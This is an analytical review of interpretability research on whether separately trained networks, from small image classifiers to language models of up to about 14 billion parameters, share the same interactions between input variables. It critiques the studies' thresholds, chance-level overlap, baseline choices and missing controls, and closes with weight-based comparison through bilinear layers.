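Networks trained separately for the same task share some of their interactions. The shared ones tend to be strong and to involve few variables, while most of those that are weaker and involve more variables appear in only one network. Researchers have reported this for small classifiers, for language models of up to about 14 billion parameters, and for image classifiers trained on different halves of a dataset. Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University co-wrote all of these studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a replication by another group would be.

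### Early results, 2023–2024

#### Small classifiers

Li and Zhang (2023) asked in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* whether AND effects describe something a network has learned or only rewrite its outputs. They reasoned that if AND effects were only a rewriting, there would be no reason to expect two separately trained networks to share the same salient effects.

The networks performed simple tasks, such as recognising a winning board in noughts and crosses, working out a location from wifi signals, detecting the digit "3" and spotting eyeglasses in photographs of faces. Some pairs of networks had the same architecture but different random starting weights, and others had different architectures.

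For the second network in each pair, Li and Zhang listed every interaction whose effect was at least 5% of that network's largest. For the first network, they raised this threshold in steps from 5% to 30%, and the share of its listed interactions that were also on the second network's list rose from about 50% to as much as 95%. Random lists of the same lengths usually overlapped by less than 5%, but they were not matched to the real lists by interaction order (see the next section).

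The strongest interactions in one network therefore nearly always had some effect in the other, but the effect could be much weaker. Even with the strictest threshold, an interaction could count as shared if its effect was 30% of the largest effect in the first network but only 5% of the largest in the second. Li and Zhang also ignored whether effects were positive or negative.

The result doesn't answer the original question, because two classifiers that respond similarly to masked images have similar AND effects whatever happens inside them. All the networks were at least 95% accurate, and many made no mistakes, so they already agreed on nearly every complete input.

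Training data can also affect how much a network relies on combinations of image parts. Li and Zhang took images of birds and of background regions, then coloured all the birds blue and all the backgrounds red, so that a network could rely on colour alone. In all three architectures they tested, combinations of several parts made up a smaller share of the interaction strength in networks trained on the coloured images than in networks trained on the originals. They did not compare the lists of interactions, but we expect two architectures trained on the coloured images to agree mostly on single parts, and a network trained on the original images to use combinations that neither of them has.

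#### The first language models

The three pairs of networks that Chen and colleagues compared in 2024 had different tasks and inputs:

| Networks | Task | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base and BERT-large | Classifying the sentiment of film reviews | 200 sentences, up to ten tokens from each |
| LLaMA and OPT-1.3B | Predicting the next word of a passage | Openings of about 30 words, ten words from each |
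| ResNet-20 and VGG-16 | Recognising the digit "3" | 100 images, eight patches from each |

In all three pairs, the networks shared a larger proportion of low-order effects than of high-order ones. The two image classifiers were particularly similar despite their different architectures. Chen and colleagues suggest that a task may have an ultimate set of interactions that all well-trained networks converge towards.

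The result for recognising a "3" is weak evidence for such a general claim. Both classifiers were 100% accurate, and eight small patches along the strokes of one digit allow few different strategies. Chen and colleagues also used joint extraction, which favours descriptions in which the networks have more in common.

Chen and colleagues also made an early claim about size. LLaMA and Aquila-7B, a language model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, shared many more interactions than the two BERT models. They think that networks first learn many interactions and later forget the incorrect ones, and that small networks lack the capacity to forget them all. Each small network would then keep its own mistakes.

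But the two comparisons differ in task as well as size. The BERT models classified the sentiment of film reviews, while the larger models predicted the next word of a text. Next-word prediction may depend on fewer words, or on more obvious combinations, than sentiment classification does. Separating the effect of size from that of task would require repeating the experiment with small and large models on the same prompts.

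Chen and colleagues also do not say what they did when the two language models predicted different words. They explain the score of the most likely word according to "the DNN", without specifying which of the two networks this means.

### Fifteen language models

The largest comparison is the June 2026 study by Lou and colleagues. Its main text lists 15 models, and its appendix adds a sixteenth, Qwen2.5-7B. Most belong to Alibaba's Qwen family or Meta's LLaMA family, and the rest include Google's BERT-large and Gemma-3-12B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-7B. Lou and colleagues compared only some of the 105 possible pairs among the 15 main-text models, both within and between families.

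They used 20 prompts from a collection of financial texts and 20 from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, all of them beginnings of sentences. They chose ten words from each prompt as input variables and explained a token that both models ranked highly.

#### Few shared interactions, but strong ones

Most interactions in each model were not shared. For each prediction, the models had between 2 and 22 shared interactions and between 58 and 78 non-shared ones, so the proportion shared was at least 2.5% (2 out of 80) and at most about 28% (22 out of 80).

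κ gives a very different impression. On the financial prompts, it ranged from 60.99% to 77.46% for pairs of more advanced models. Lou and colleagues conclude that more than two thirds of these models' prediction scores come from shared interactions, but the lower end of their own range is below two thirds.

The low counts and the high κ are compatible, because the shared interactions were stronger on average and the effects of the non-shared ones mostly cancelled. Suppose a model has 20 shared interactions, each with an effect of +0.2, and 60 non-shared ones with an average absolute effect of 0.08. If the non-shared effects cancel until only 1.7 remains, we get these results:

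| Measure | Calculation | Shared proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of interactions | 20 / 80 | 25% |
| Total strength | 4.0 / 8.8 | 45% |
| κ | 4.0 / 5.7 | 70% |

These effects are invented, but the counts and κ are similar to those in the study. Lou and colleagues plot the strength of shared and non-shared interactions at each order but do not report an overall strength ratio, which would show how much of κ comes from cancellation.

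The plots show that the shared interactions were concentrated at low orders and mostly raised the target token's score. The non-shared interactions more often involved many words.

#### How precise are the averages?

The results varied a great deal between prompts, with shared interactions dominating the prediction in some and non-shared interactions in others. An average over 20 prompts is therefore imprecise. For example, if κ had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between prompts, the average would have a standard error of 25/√20, or 5.6 points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 11 points in each direction. The whole range among advanced models, from 60.99% to 77.46%, is only 16.5 points wide.

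Lou and colleagues do not give error bars, so we can't tell which of these pairs are really more similar than others. They describe the sample as sufficient for an initial exploration. Every pair of models is tested on prompts from the same set, which could make estimates of the differences between pairs more precise than the averages. But the target token can change from one pair to the next, which reduces this advantage.

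Using more prompts would matter less if a model reused the same interactions, as classifiers seem to do when their inputs always have the same parts. Zhang and colleagues divided 50 photographs of people wearing glasses into nine parts, such as the nose and the left eye, and extracted interactions from one image classifier, ResNet-50. The 100 most frequent interactions accounted for an average of 83.0% of the salient interactions in each photograph. The figure was 68.7% for a network that classified three-dimensional models of motorbikes.

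Interactions involve different words in each text, so we can't compile a similar list for arbitrary prompts. Twenty sentences cover very little of what a language model can do, and the agreement on them may not be typical.

#### General text

On WikiText, Lou and colleagues found the same overall pattern as on the financial prompts. Recent models, including Qwen3-8B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, generally had higher κ with one another, while BERT-large, Falcon-7B and the small Qwen2.5-1.5B tended to have lower values.

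This makes it less likely that the result depends on financial language. The models may still have learned the same interactions because they were trained on the same texts. Developers commonly train language models on Wikipedia, and WikiText has been public since 2016, so most of the models were probably trained on these articles. Two models that have both memorised a sentence may respond to the same words in it without using the same patterns on new text. Sentences written after the models were trained would provide a better test.

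### Two pairs of similar size

Zhang and colleagues compared two pairs of language models in August 2026:

- Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B;
- Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

They explained only tokens that both models ranked as the most likely continuation. This is stricter than the rule in Lou and colleagues' study, which can select a token that neither model ranks first. The results therefore show how far two models use the same interactions when their top predictions match, but not how often those predictions match.

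In both pairs, the models shared a larger proportion of interaction strength at orders 1 and 2 than at higher orders. Zhang and colleagues found too few interactions at orders 8 to 10 to draw conclusions.

Order 2, which covers pairs of words, is the lowest order that shows whether two models combine words in the same way. High agreement at this order suggests that models from different companies learn some of the same word pairs. However, the order at which agreement falls depends partly on noise, which affects larger sets of words more.

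The two models in each pair are about the same size, so this experiment cannot show whether larger models share more interactions. It is more informative about lineage. DeepSeek made its distilled models by training existing models on text generated by its larger model, R1. The distilled model in the first pair started as a LLaMA model, and the one in the second pair as a Qwen model. Each was compared with a model from another family, so neither result comes from comparing a model with the one it started from.

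A comparison between the distilled 14-billion-parameter model and Qwen2.5-14B, the model DeepSeek made it from, would also have been useful. Zhang and colleagues had already extracted interactions from Qwen2.5-14B. If the distilled model shared 80% of its second-order strength with its parent and 75% with Phi-4, common ancestry would add little. If it shared only 30% with Phi-4, much of what it uses would be inherited.

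### Changing the training data

The studies of language models compare networks whose training data the researchers did not control. A more direct test is to vary the data deliberately, as He and colleagues proposed in 2025 with the reference network described earlier.

Earlier work tested whether an interaction generalises by checking whether it often appeared in test inputs and consistently supported the same category. For text, this means searching many sentences for each combination of words. A reference network replaces the search, because the experimenter can run it and the original network on the same input and compare their lists of interactions.

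#### Two networks trained on separate halves

Zhang and colleagues applied this test to Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. They divided its training images into two equal halves with no images in common, then trained a VGG-16 network on each half. The first was the network they wanted to study, and the second was the reference network. These are the proportions of the first network's interaction strength that the reference network shared:

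| Interactions in the first network | Proportion shared |
|---|---|
| Order 1 | over 70% |
| Order 6 | 32.75% |
| All positive effects | 42.7% |
| All negative effects | 31.6% |

Positive effects raise the score of the correct category, so the first network shared more of its evidence for the right answer than of its evidence against it. The shared proportion of all positive effects is also far below the 70% for single image parts, which means that much of the network's strength came from larger combinations of image parts.

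These results show that networks with the same architecture and task can differ greatly in their interactions when their training images differ, but they don't show how much of the difference the images caused. Two networks trained on the same half from different random starting weights would also disagree to some extent, as would two noisy extractions. If two networks trained on the same half shared only 35% of their interaction strength at order 6, changing the training images would account for very little of the disagreement in the table. Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

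The method also assumes that whatever the reference network learns from the held-out images reflects them. Zhang and colleagues argue that its interactions "naturally generalize to the testing data". But a reference network can overfit its half of the data, just as the first network can overfit the other half. Requiring an interaction to appear in both networks removes many of the interactions that come from overfitting, since the two halves contain different images. It doesn't remove misleading patterns that occur throughout the dataset, the same problem as with the two BERT models trained on the same reviews.

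An interaction that is missing from the reference network may still generalise. The network might have learned another way to recognise the same category, or the interaction's effect might have fallen just below the threshold. The proportions in the table are therefore better read as agreement between two networks than as the exact share of useful interactions.

Both networks are VGG-16s, so some interactions may be typical of that architecture. These would count as generalisable here but not in a comparison with, say, a ResNet. Training several architectures on each half of the training data would show whether the data or the architecture matters more.

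Finally, the masking doesn't remove the same information from both networks. For image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues mask blocks in an early layer instead of image pixels. By that stage, each network has processed the complete image through its first few layers, and separately trained networks may have stored different information in the same block.

#### Changes during training

Zhang and colleagues also examined the first network after 8 of its 256 epochs, or passes through its training images. Most of its interaction strength was then at orders 1 and 2, and a large proportion of it was already shared with the reference network. Higher-order interactions were much weaker than at the end of training.

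They tracked these changes in more detail by training a VGG-16 network on the full training set and extracting interactions from 200 validation images, one from each category. Training had two phases:

1. At first, the network strengthened its low-order interactions and weakened the medium- and high-order ones.
2. When it began to overfit, the medium- and high-order interactions became stronger again.

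These changes are in relative strength. Scores tend to grow during training, so Zhang and colleagues divided the effects at each stage by a measure of overall strength. A low-order interaction could therefore lose share in the second phase without becoming weaker in absolute terms.

He and colleagues describe three phases, because they also consider the loss, a measure of prediction error, on test data:

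| Phase | Interactions | Loss on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The network removes many that don't generalise and learns a few simple ones that do | Falls |
| 2 | It learns more complex ones, which generalise less well | Falls more slowly |
| 3 | It learns still more complex ones, few of which generalise | Stops falling and may rise |

The two accounts are compatible. Zhang and colleagues' second phase roughly corresponds to He and colleagues' third, and He and colleagues distinguish an intermediate period in which complex interactions still bring some benefit. Another 2025 paper from the group, *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, reports that interactions that generalise become weaker as their order rises, while those that don't are strongest at medium orders.

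He et al. call the learning of non-generalisable interactions "the direct cause" of the gap between training and test loss. Their evidence is that both increase at the same time. But the interaction effects add up to the network's score, so a network whose effects don't carry over to new inputs must make worse predictions on those inputs. This makes the two closely connected almost by definition. Showing that particular interactions cause the gap would require suppressing them during training and seeing whether the gap shrinks.

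The overlap between two networks may therefore depend on how long each one trained. Two networks stopped early would have mostly simple interactions and could look very similar. If they trained until they overfitted, they could look much less similar even though they still used the simple interactions in the same way. So we should compare networks at several points in training, or at least at a similar test loss.

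It is uncertain whether language models develop in the same way. VGG-16 was trained on the same photographs up to 256 times, while a large language model is usually trained on most of its text only once or a few times, so this kind of overfitting may account for less of the interactions that language models share.

### Does size or capability explain the agreement?

Lou and colleagues suggest that more advanced language models converge towards a common set of interactions. The table lists the models they name as having higher or lower κ, with each model's release year and number of parameters. A dash means they do not name the model for those prompts.

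| Model | Year | Parameters (billions) | κ on financial prompts | κ on WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2018 | 0.3 | lower | lower |
| RoBERTa-large | 2019 | 0.4 | lower | – |
| Falcon-7B | 2023 | 7 | lower | lower |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2024 | 1.5 | – | lower |
| LLaMA3-8B | 2024 | 8 | higher | higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2024 | 14 | higher | higher |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 2025 | 8 | higher | higher |
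| GLM-Z1-9B | 2025 | 9 | higher | higher |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2025 | 12 | higher | higher |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8 | higher | higher |

Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Falcon-7B is almost as large as LLaMA3-8B but is in the lower group. Release year doesn't explain it either, because Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B came out together but are in different groups. Comparing them gives the best evidence that size matters, since they belong to the same family and generation. But this is one comparison on 20 prompts, and the two models may not have been paired with the same partners.

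Capability could explain both exceptions, since LLaMA3-8B is generally more capable than Falcon-7B, and Qwen2.5-14B is more capable than its smaller relative. However, Lou and colleagues call some models advanced without measuring capability or using benchmark scores, so we can't check whether κ rises steadily with performance. Phi-4 would be informative because it is one of the largest and most capable models they tested, but they do not name it in either group.

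#### BERT and RoBERTa learned a different task

BERT-large and RoBERTa-large are the oldest and smallest models in the table, but they also differ in training task. They learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, while the other models learned to predict the next token from the text before it. A prompt that stops mid-sentence is therefore normal for Qwen but unusual for BERT.

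Low agreement between BERT and a newer model could therefore come from this difference in training, so it doesn't show that weaker models in general rely on interactions that other models don't use. Without BERT and RoBERTa, the evidence for a link between agreement and capability comes mainly from Falcon-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

#### Some models are related

High agreement between LLaMA3-8B and its close relative DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, a further-trained LLaMA model, would be unsurprising, since further training may leave many interactions unchanged. Lou and colleagues point out that they also found agreement of 60.99% to 77.46% between models from different families, so shared ancestry cannot fully explain the agreement.

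But separate model families are not fully independent, because developers draw on many of the same public sources, including web pages, Wikipedia and computer code, and some train their models on text written by other models. Newer models have also generally trained on much more text than older ones. Two newer models may agree more than two older ones because their training sets cover the same material more completely, even if neither has a better way of combining words.

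#### The models also agree more on the answer

More capable models may make more similar predictions, which affects the choice of target token. If two models both predict "rules" as the next word, the experiment explains a prediction they share. If their predictions differ, one or both models may assign a low probability to the token with the best combined rank. If only one does, we would be comparing why one model predicts a word with why the other doesn't.

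κ for two strong models and κ for a strong and a weak model can therefore refer to different tokens, even on the same prompt. Explaining one fixed token in every model would remove this difference. It would also help to group prompts by how closely the models' probabilities match. If κ were still higher for advanced models within each group, the result would point to something beyond similar answers.

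#### Larger and closed models

The study includes no model with more than about 14 billion parameters and no closed frontier model. Its newest models date from the first half of 2025.

Closed models pose a problem beyond cost, because masking words through their embeddings requires access to the model's internals. Outside researchers could instead delete words or replace them with a neutral symbol, but for a fair comparison they would have to mask words the same way in the open models. They would also need the probability of the chosen token, which the provider may not reveal.

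It is therefore unknown whether the apparent trend continues in larger models. They could share more interactions if they all capture the same regularities of language more closely, or fewer if some learn additional complex combinations that others lack.

The experiments also cover only the next token after a short prompt. This is especially limiting for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, two models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Two such models could use the same word combinations to choose the next token but reason towards an answer in different ways. Lou and colleagues suggest extending the method to track interactions at each step of a longer text.

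A better test of size would be to train one architecture at several sizes on the same text, then repeat this with a second body of text. If larger models shared more interactions even when their training texts differed, size would explain the agreement more convincingly than shared training data. Comparing models that differ only in their random starting weights would show how much agreement to expect when size and data stay the same.

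## How much agreement arises from chance and experimental choices

If we picked the interactions of two models at random, their lists would still overlap, because both lists use the same ten words. The measured overlap also depends on how the experimenter masks the input, which words they select and which token they explain.

### Overlap between random lists

We calculated the chance levels below ourselves; they do not come from the published studies. Ten words form 1,023 non-empty sets, and each can act as an AND or an OR, which gives 2,046 possible interactions. Suppose we draw 80 of them at random for each of two models. Each interaction drawn for the first model has an 80/2,046 chance of also being drawn for the second, so we expect 80 × 80/2,046 ≈ 3.1 shared interactions. If positive and negative effects are equally common, we expect half of these to have matching signs, which leaves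 about 1.6.

Lou and colleagues found 2 to 22 shared interactions per prediction, which ranges from close to this chance level to far above it.

However, the number of salient interactions varies with order, and so does the number of possible sets. If 8 of the 10 single words are salient in each model, we expect the models to share 8 × 8/10 = 6.4 of them by chance. If 15 of the 252 sets of five words are salient in each, we expect only 0.9 to be shared. Chance alone would therefore make the models share 80% of their salient single words but only 6% of their salient sets of five. This difference could explain part of the finding that networks mostly share low-order interactions.

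AND and OR interactions mean the same thing when they involve only one word. An extraction can still split that word's effect between the two types, so we should add the two parts before counting shared interactions. Otherwise, one word could count as two shared interactions, or as none if it appears as an AND in one model and an OR in the other.

Single words raise the chance level for the whole list. If each model's 80 interactions include 8 single words and we draw the other 72 at random from the larger sets, the expected overlap rises from 3.1 to 9.0. If 20 of those 72 are word pairs, it rises to 12.2. Lou and colleagues don't report counts by order, so we can't calculate the chance level for their models. Some of their pairs of models must differ from this example, since two models with 8 salient single words each share at least 6 of them, unless the signs differ.

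Chance can also produce a high κ. Suppose we choose 8 of an input's 10 words at random for each model as its salient single words, each with an effect of +0.5. Suppose also that each model's other interactions add up to +0.5 and match none of the other model's. On average, the shared words contribute 3.2 out of a total of 4.5, so κ is 71%, which is within the range of 61% to 77% that Lou and colleagues report for advanced models.

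#### Which orders match in one sentence

Random selection favours orders with few possible sets, including single words and the highest orders, since ten words form only one set of ten. Chen and colleagues list every interaction their two BERT models share for one sentence, under both separate and joint extraction. The table combines the two lists, which contain 41 interactions in total.

| Tokens in the interaction | Possible sets | Shared interactions |
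|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 19 |
| 2 | 45 | 18 |
| 3 to 9 | 967 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 |

Random selection would produce roughly this pattern, including the matches at order 10. This example is only one sentence, and two models that had learned the same simple patterns would also agree on single tokens. We therefore can't tell from low orders alone whether the models learned the same patterns or matched by chance.

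Agreement on medium-sized sets of image blocks is better evidence than agreement on single blocks. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues with two image classifiers, the second network shared 32.75% of the first one's interaction strength at order 6. Ten image blocks allow 420 AND and OR interactions of that order, so even if each network had 20 of them, we would expect less than 5% agreement by chance. Chance could account for much more of the 70% agreement found for single blocks.

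#### How training changes the chance level

Before training, a network with random weights has mainly medium-order interactions, according to *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024). Cheng and colleagues found that the shift to low orders early in training, described above for VGG-16, also occurs in BERT-Medium.

A shift to lower-order interactions would by itself make two networks more similar. Suppose each network has 30 salient interactions. If we draw them all at random from orders 4 to 6, we expect the networks to share 0.7 of them, or 2%. If we instead draw 8 single words and 22 pairs for each, we expect them to share 11.8, or 39%. The overlap therefore grows even if the networks learn nothing in common about which words belong together. The overlap between advanced language models could be higher for the same reason, if their interactions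 have lower orders than those of weaker models.

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* offers a theory of these changes that treats training as a gradual reduction of noise in the network's weights. In this theory, how strongly noise suppresses interactions of a given order depends on the number of input variables and the amount of noise, not on which interactions the network finally learns. Two networks could therefore have interactions of similar strength at each order but between different sets of words.

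The theory cannot show whether different networks converge on similar interactions, because it assumes a fixed set of "true" interactions for each network to learn. The paper justifies this simplification partly by citing earlier findings that different networks learn similar interactions.

### The baseline value

A baseline value should remove a word or image patch without adding anything new. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested this on 20 handwritten digits from MNIST and 20 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid, masked random squares and measured the total interaction strength in the masked image. They then subtracted the strength in white noise and divided by the strength in the original image. A low ratio means masking removed most interactions and created few new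 ones.

| Replacement for the masked squares | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred version of the image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values predicted from the visible squares | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The average value was the best of the first four methods on MNIST and the worst on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, images masked with zeros had more interaction strength than the originals, even after the correction for noise.

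Chen and colleagues masked patches with zeros when they compared two classifiers of the digit "3". They masked only patches along the digit's strokes, so the ratio may have been different in their experiment. But zeros appear black in these images, so masking a patch cuts a gap into a white stroke. If both classifiers respond to such gaps, they will share interactions that the masking created.

#### One interaction can become several

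Ren and colleagues also show how a wrong baseline divides one interaction into several. Suppose a network computes

f(x) = (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3),

and the input is x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4. With baselines of 2 and 3, either masked variable makes the output zero, so the only effect is 1 for the pair. With baselines of 1 and 1, the fully masked output is 2, the single effects are −4 and −3, and the effect of the pair is 6. Both descriptions reproduce the output of 1 on the complete input.

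In a product like this, *m* wrong baselines can turn one interaction into as many as 2ᵐ effects, including the constant. The additional effects all have lower orders than the original. Suppose one network has an interaction among words *a* to *f*, and another has one among words *c* to *h*. With the right baselines, the networks share no interactions. If all the baselines are wrong, both networks can have effects for every non-empty subset of *c*, *d*, *e* and *f*, so they can appear to share up to 15 interactions, all of order 4 or lower.

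A wrong baseline can also reverse the sign of a Shapley value. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a variable's Shapley value was −0.06 with the correct baselines, +0.87 with zeros and +0.19 with average values. Across a set of artificial functions with known Shapley values, zeros gave the correct value for 83% of variables and averages for 73%. The difference between baselines can be small. For a decision tree that classified MNIST digits, zeros and averages were both about 93% accurate, compared with 97% for learned baselines.

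#### Learned baselines

Critics often object that masking produces inputs unlike the training data. Ren and colleagues reply that an input can look unnatural to us without triggering new patterns in a network. They propose choosing the baseline that leaves the fewest interactions, and approximate this by penalising low-order effects. This method identified the correct baseline about 98% of the time on 100 artificial functions with two possible baselines for each variable.

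We don't know the right baseline for a real network, so the method assumes that the simplest explanation is correct. The ratios in the table also favour the method, because it reduces the same kind of interaction strength that they measure.

Lou and colleagues report no results with a second baseline. Repeating the comparison with two or three baselines for each model would show which shared interactions depend on the choice of baseline.

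### Grouping and choosing words

The choice of input variables can make the same models look identical or completely different. Models A, B and C from the film review all score 2 when "boring" and "disappointing" are both present. The table shows their interactions under different choices of input variables.

| Treatment of the words | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate variables | AND effect of 2 | OR effect of 2 | 1 for each word |
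| One variable containing both words | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only "boring" is a variable; "disappointing" stays in place | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If we group the words, all three models share the same interaction. Larger groups hide differences within each group and lower the order of the remaining interactions. If only "boring" is a variable, models A and C share its positive effect, but it has no effect in model B because "disappointing" is always present.

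The published studies divide text into input variables differently. Zhang and colleagues select meaningful phrases by hand, Lou and colleagues use words, and Chen and colleagues use tokens for film reviews. In the sentence from the table of shared interactions, BERT splits "drizzle" into "dr", "-iz" and "-zle". Chen and colleagues treated the last two as separate variables and left "dr" unmasked. The fragment "-iz" had an effect of about 0.7 to 0.8 in both models and counted as a shared interaction. Masking whole words prevents fragments from being counted this way.

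The rule for choosing words matters too. For longer prompts, Lou and colleagues use a rule meant to remove unimportant words. It would exclude the preposition "without", which Chen and colleagues included in the same sentence. But "without" alone had an absolute effect of more than 1 in BERT-large, one of the strongest in that model.

For images, Zhang and colleagues divide an early layer into 25 blocks and select the ten with the highest average activation. They don't say which network's activations they used when comparing two networks, though these can differ for the same image. Blocks that are highly active in one network may matter less in the other.

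Lou and colleagues argue that a small set of meaningful words is often enough to estimate how consistent two models are. This is plausible for an average over many prompts, but they tested 20 prompts from each dataset and selected ten words at random from each prompt. A prompt with 20 suitable words allows 184,756 such selections. Repeating the extraction with several selections would show how much the result varies with the choice of words, and each selection would require 1,024 runs per model.

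### The threshold and the target token

A lower threshold makes both lists longer, and the expected number of chance matches grows with the square of their length. For random lists from ten words, we expect:

| Interactions in each list | Shared by chance | Share of each list |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 | 2.4% |
| 80 | 3.1 | 3.9% |
| 150 | 11.0 | 7.3% |

Lou and colleagues state that a prompt usually has 50 to 150 interactions, so the chance level could vary ninefold between prompts. The threshold can change the measured overlap by much more than this, as it did for Li and Zhang's small classifiers. A fair comparison would include both the overlap and the chance level at several thresholds.

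The target token affects the chance level by changing how often effects have the same sign. A token that ranks highly in both models usually has a much higher score on the complete prompt than on the fully masked one, so positive effects must outweigh negative ones in both models. If 90% of the effects are positive in each model, two effects drawn at random have the same sign 82% of the time instead of 50%. For lists of 80, this raises the chance level from 1.6 to 2.6.

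When both models favour a token, the input may also contain an obvious cue for it. Almost any language model would predict "York" after "New", for example, so agreement on that prediction would be weak evidence of agreement on other text. We could also explain the second-ranked token, or a token that only one of the models favours, and see how much the overlap falls. Neither of the 2026 studies reports such a test.

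### Controls

These controls would help separate common learning from chance and from effects of the method:

| Control | What it measures | What the studies report |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated extraction from one model | How far the method agrees with itself | Chen and colleagues found at most 21% overlap, for separate extraction only |
| Same architecture and data, different starting weights | How similar two trained networks can be expected to look | Li and Zhang included such pairs of small classifiers; the two classifiers in Zhang and colleagues also had different training images |
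| Untrained networks | Agreement due to architecture and masking | *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* gives their interaction strength at each order, but not their overlap |
| Random lists with the same number of interactions at each order | Agreement due to combinatorics | Li and Zhang used random lists of the same total length |
| Shuffled word labels | Agreement due to the number, order and strength of the interactions | No results in the 2026 studies |
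| Pairs matched for output agreement | Whether capable models agree on more than the answer | Zhang and colleagues required the same top token, but did not match the probabilities |

Lou and colleagues report none of these controls, although they provide the main evidence that advanced language models converge.

Interpreting any other result requires repeating the extraction on the same model. If two such extractions share 50% of their interactions, an overlap of 45% between two different models is almost as high as the method can measure. If they share 95%, the same 45% means the models differ considerably. The repetitions should use the same procedure as the comparison, including the choice of starting values.

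#### Shuffling the words

Without running the models again, we can randomly exchange the words in one model's list of interactions, for example by replacing "fly" with "market" in every interaction that contains it. The effects, signs and orders stay the same. We then calculate the overlap ratio or κ with the other model's unchanged list, and repeat the shuffle and calculation 1,000 times. If the real κ is 70% and the shuffled lists average 65%, most of the agreement doesn't depend on which words the models use.

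Two models can get a high result compared with shuffled lists just by agreeing on which words matter, even if they combine those words differently. Suppose each model has five salient pairs of the same type, all containing "airspace". Only nine such pairs are possible, so we expect the models to share 5 × 5/9 ≈ 2.8 by chance. Shuffling would give a much lower figure on average, because it usually replaces "airspace" with a different word in one of the lists. To test for shared combinations, we would need random lists in which each word appears as often as it does in the real list.

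#### Matching the outputs

To control for output agreement, it makes more sense to match pairs of models on their scores for the complete prompts only. Matching them on every masked state would remove the differences that the interactions describe. For example, we could compare a pair of advanced models with a mixed pair of one advanced and one weaker model, using prompts on which the two models in each pair differ by less than 0.2 in the log-odds of the same token. If the advanced pair still shared more interactions than the mixed pair, after correcting each for its own chance level, similar answers on the complete prompts could not explain the difference.

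## Comparing interactions directly from the weights

The masking-based measures depend on a baseline value, a selection of input variables and an extraction method. None of these is necessary if a network computes a polynomial, because multiplying out its weights gives a coefficient for every combination of inputs. We can then compare two such networks without running them.

### Bilinear layers

An ordinary layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinear function to each result. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A *bilinear layer* multiplies the input by two matrices, L and R, and multiplies the two results entry by entry. A third matrix, P, combines these products into outputs:

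f(x) = P((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)),

where ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. Each hidden unit therefore multiplies one weighted sum of the inputs by another. If the two sums are x₁ + 2x₂ and 3x₁ + x₃, the unit computes

(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ + x₃) = 3x₁² + 6x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + 2x₂x₃.

The layer adds up such products, so each output is a quadratic polynomial. In output *i*, the product of inputs *j* and *k* has the weight Σ P_ih · L_hj · R_hk, summed over the hidden units *h*. These weights form a table with three indices, called a third-order *tensor*. Lee Sharkey described bilinear layers this way in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023). Adding a constant input of 1 lets the polynomial also include single inputs and a constant.

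Unlike a coefficient, which is fixed for the network, an interaction effect depends on the input. With a baseline of 0, the AND effect of x₁ and x₂ in the example is 6x₁x₂, which is 12 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and zero when either variable is zero. The term 3x₁² involves only one variable, so it contributes to an effect of order 1.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, read an interaction of this kind from the weights of a small language model trained on children's stories. The inputs were features, which are patterns in the model's activations, identified beforehand. One output feature made words such as "good" more likely after a negation. Its largest coefficients were for pairs of a negation feature, for words such as "not", and a feature that makes words such as "bad" more likely. The coefficients of each feature with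 itself were negligible, so the output feature depended on having both, much like an AND.

### Different weights for the same polynomial

A network can compute the polynomial x₁² − x₂² with one hidden unit, which multiplies x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂. Another network can compute it with two units, one that squares x₁ and one that squares x₂, by subtracting the second unit's output from the first's. These networks have different numbers of weights, so we can't compare their weights one by one.

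Multiplying out the weights gives these coefficients, where "left" refers to the sum from L and "right" to the sum from R:

| Left input | Right input | One hidden unit | Two hidden units | Both after symmetrising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ | x₂ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | x₂ | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The middle rows differ, but x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same product, so the coefficients −1 and 1 cancel for every input. *Symmetrising* the tensor replaces both coefficients with their average, 0. This raises the cosine between the networks' coefficients from 0.71 to 1.

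Multiplying out the weights removes other irrelevant differences. Changing the order of the hidden units leaves the coefficients the same, as does doubling every weight in L and halving every weight in R.

For a polynomial of degree *n*, symmetrising averages the coefficients over all orderings of the *n* factors. Polarisation, a classical result, guarantees that each polynomial then has exactly one symmetric tensor. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same correspondence for networks whose neurons raise a weighted sum to a fixed power.

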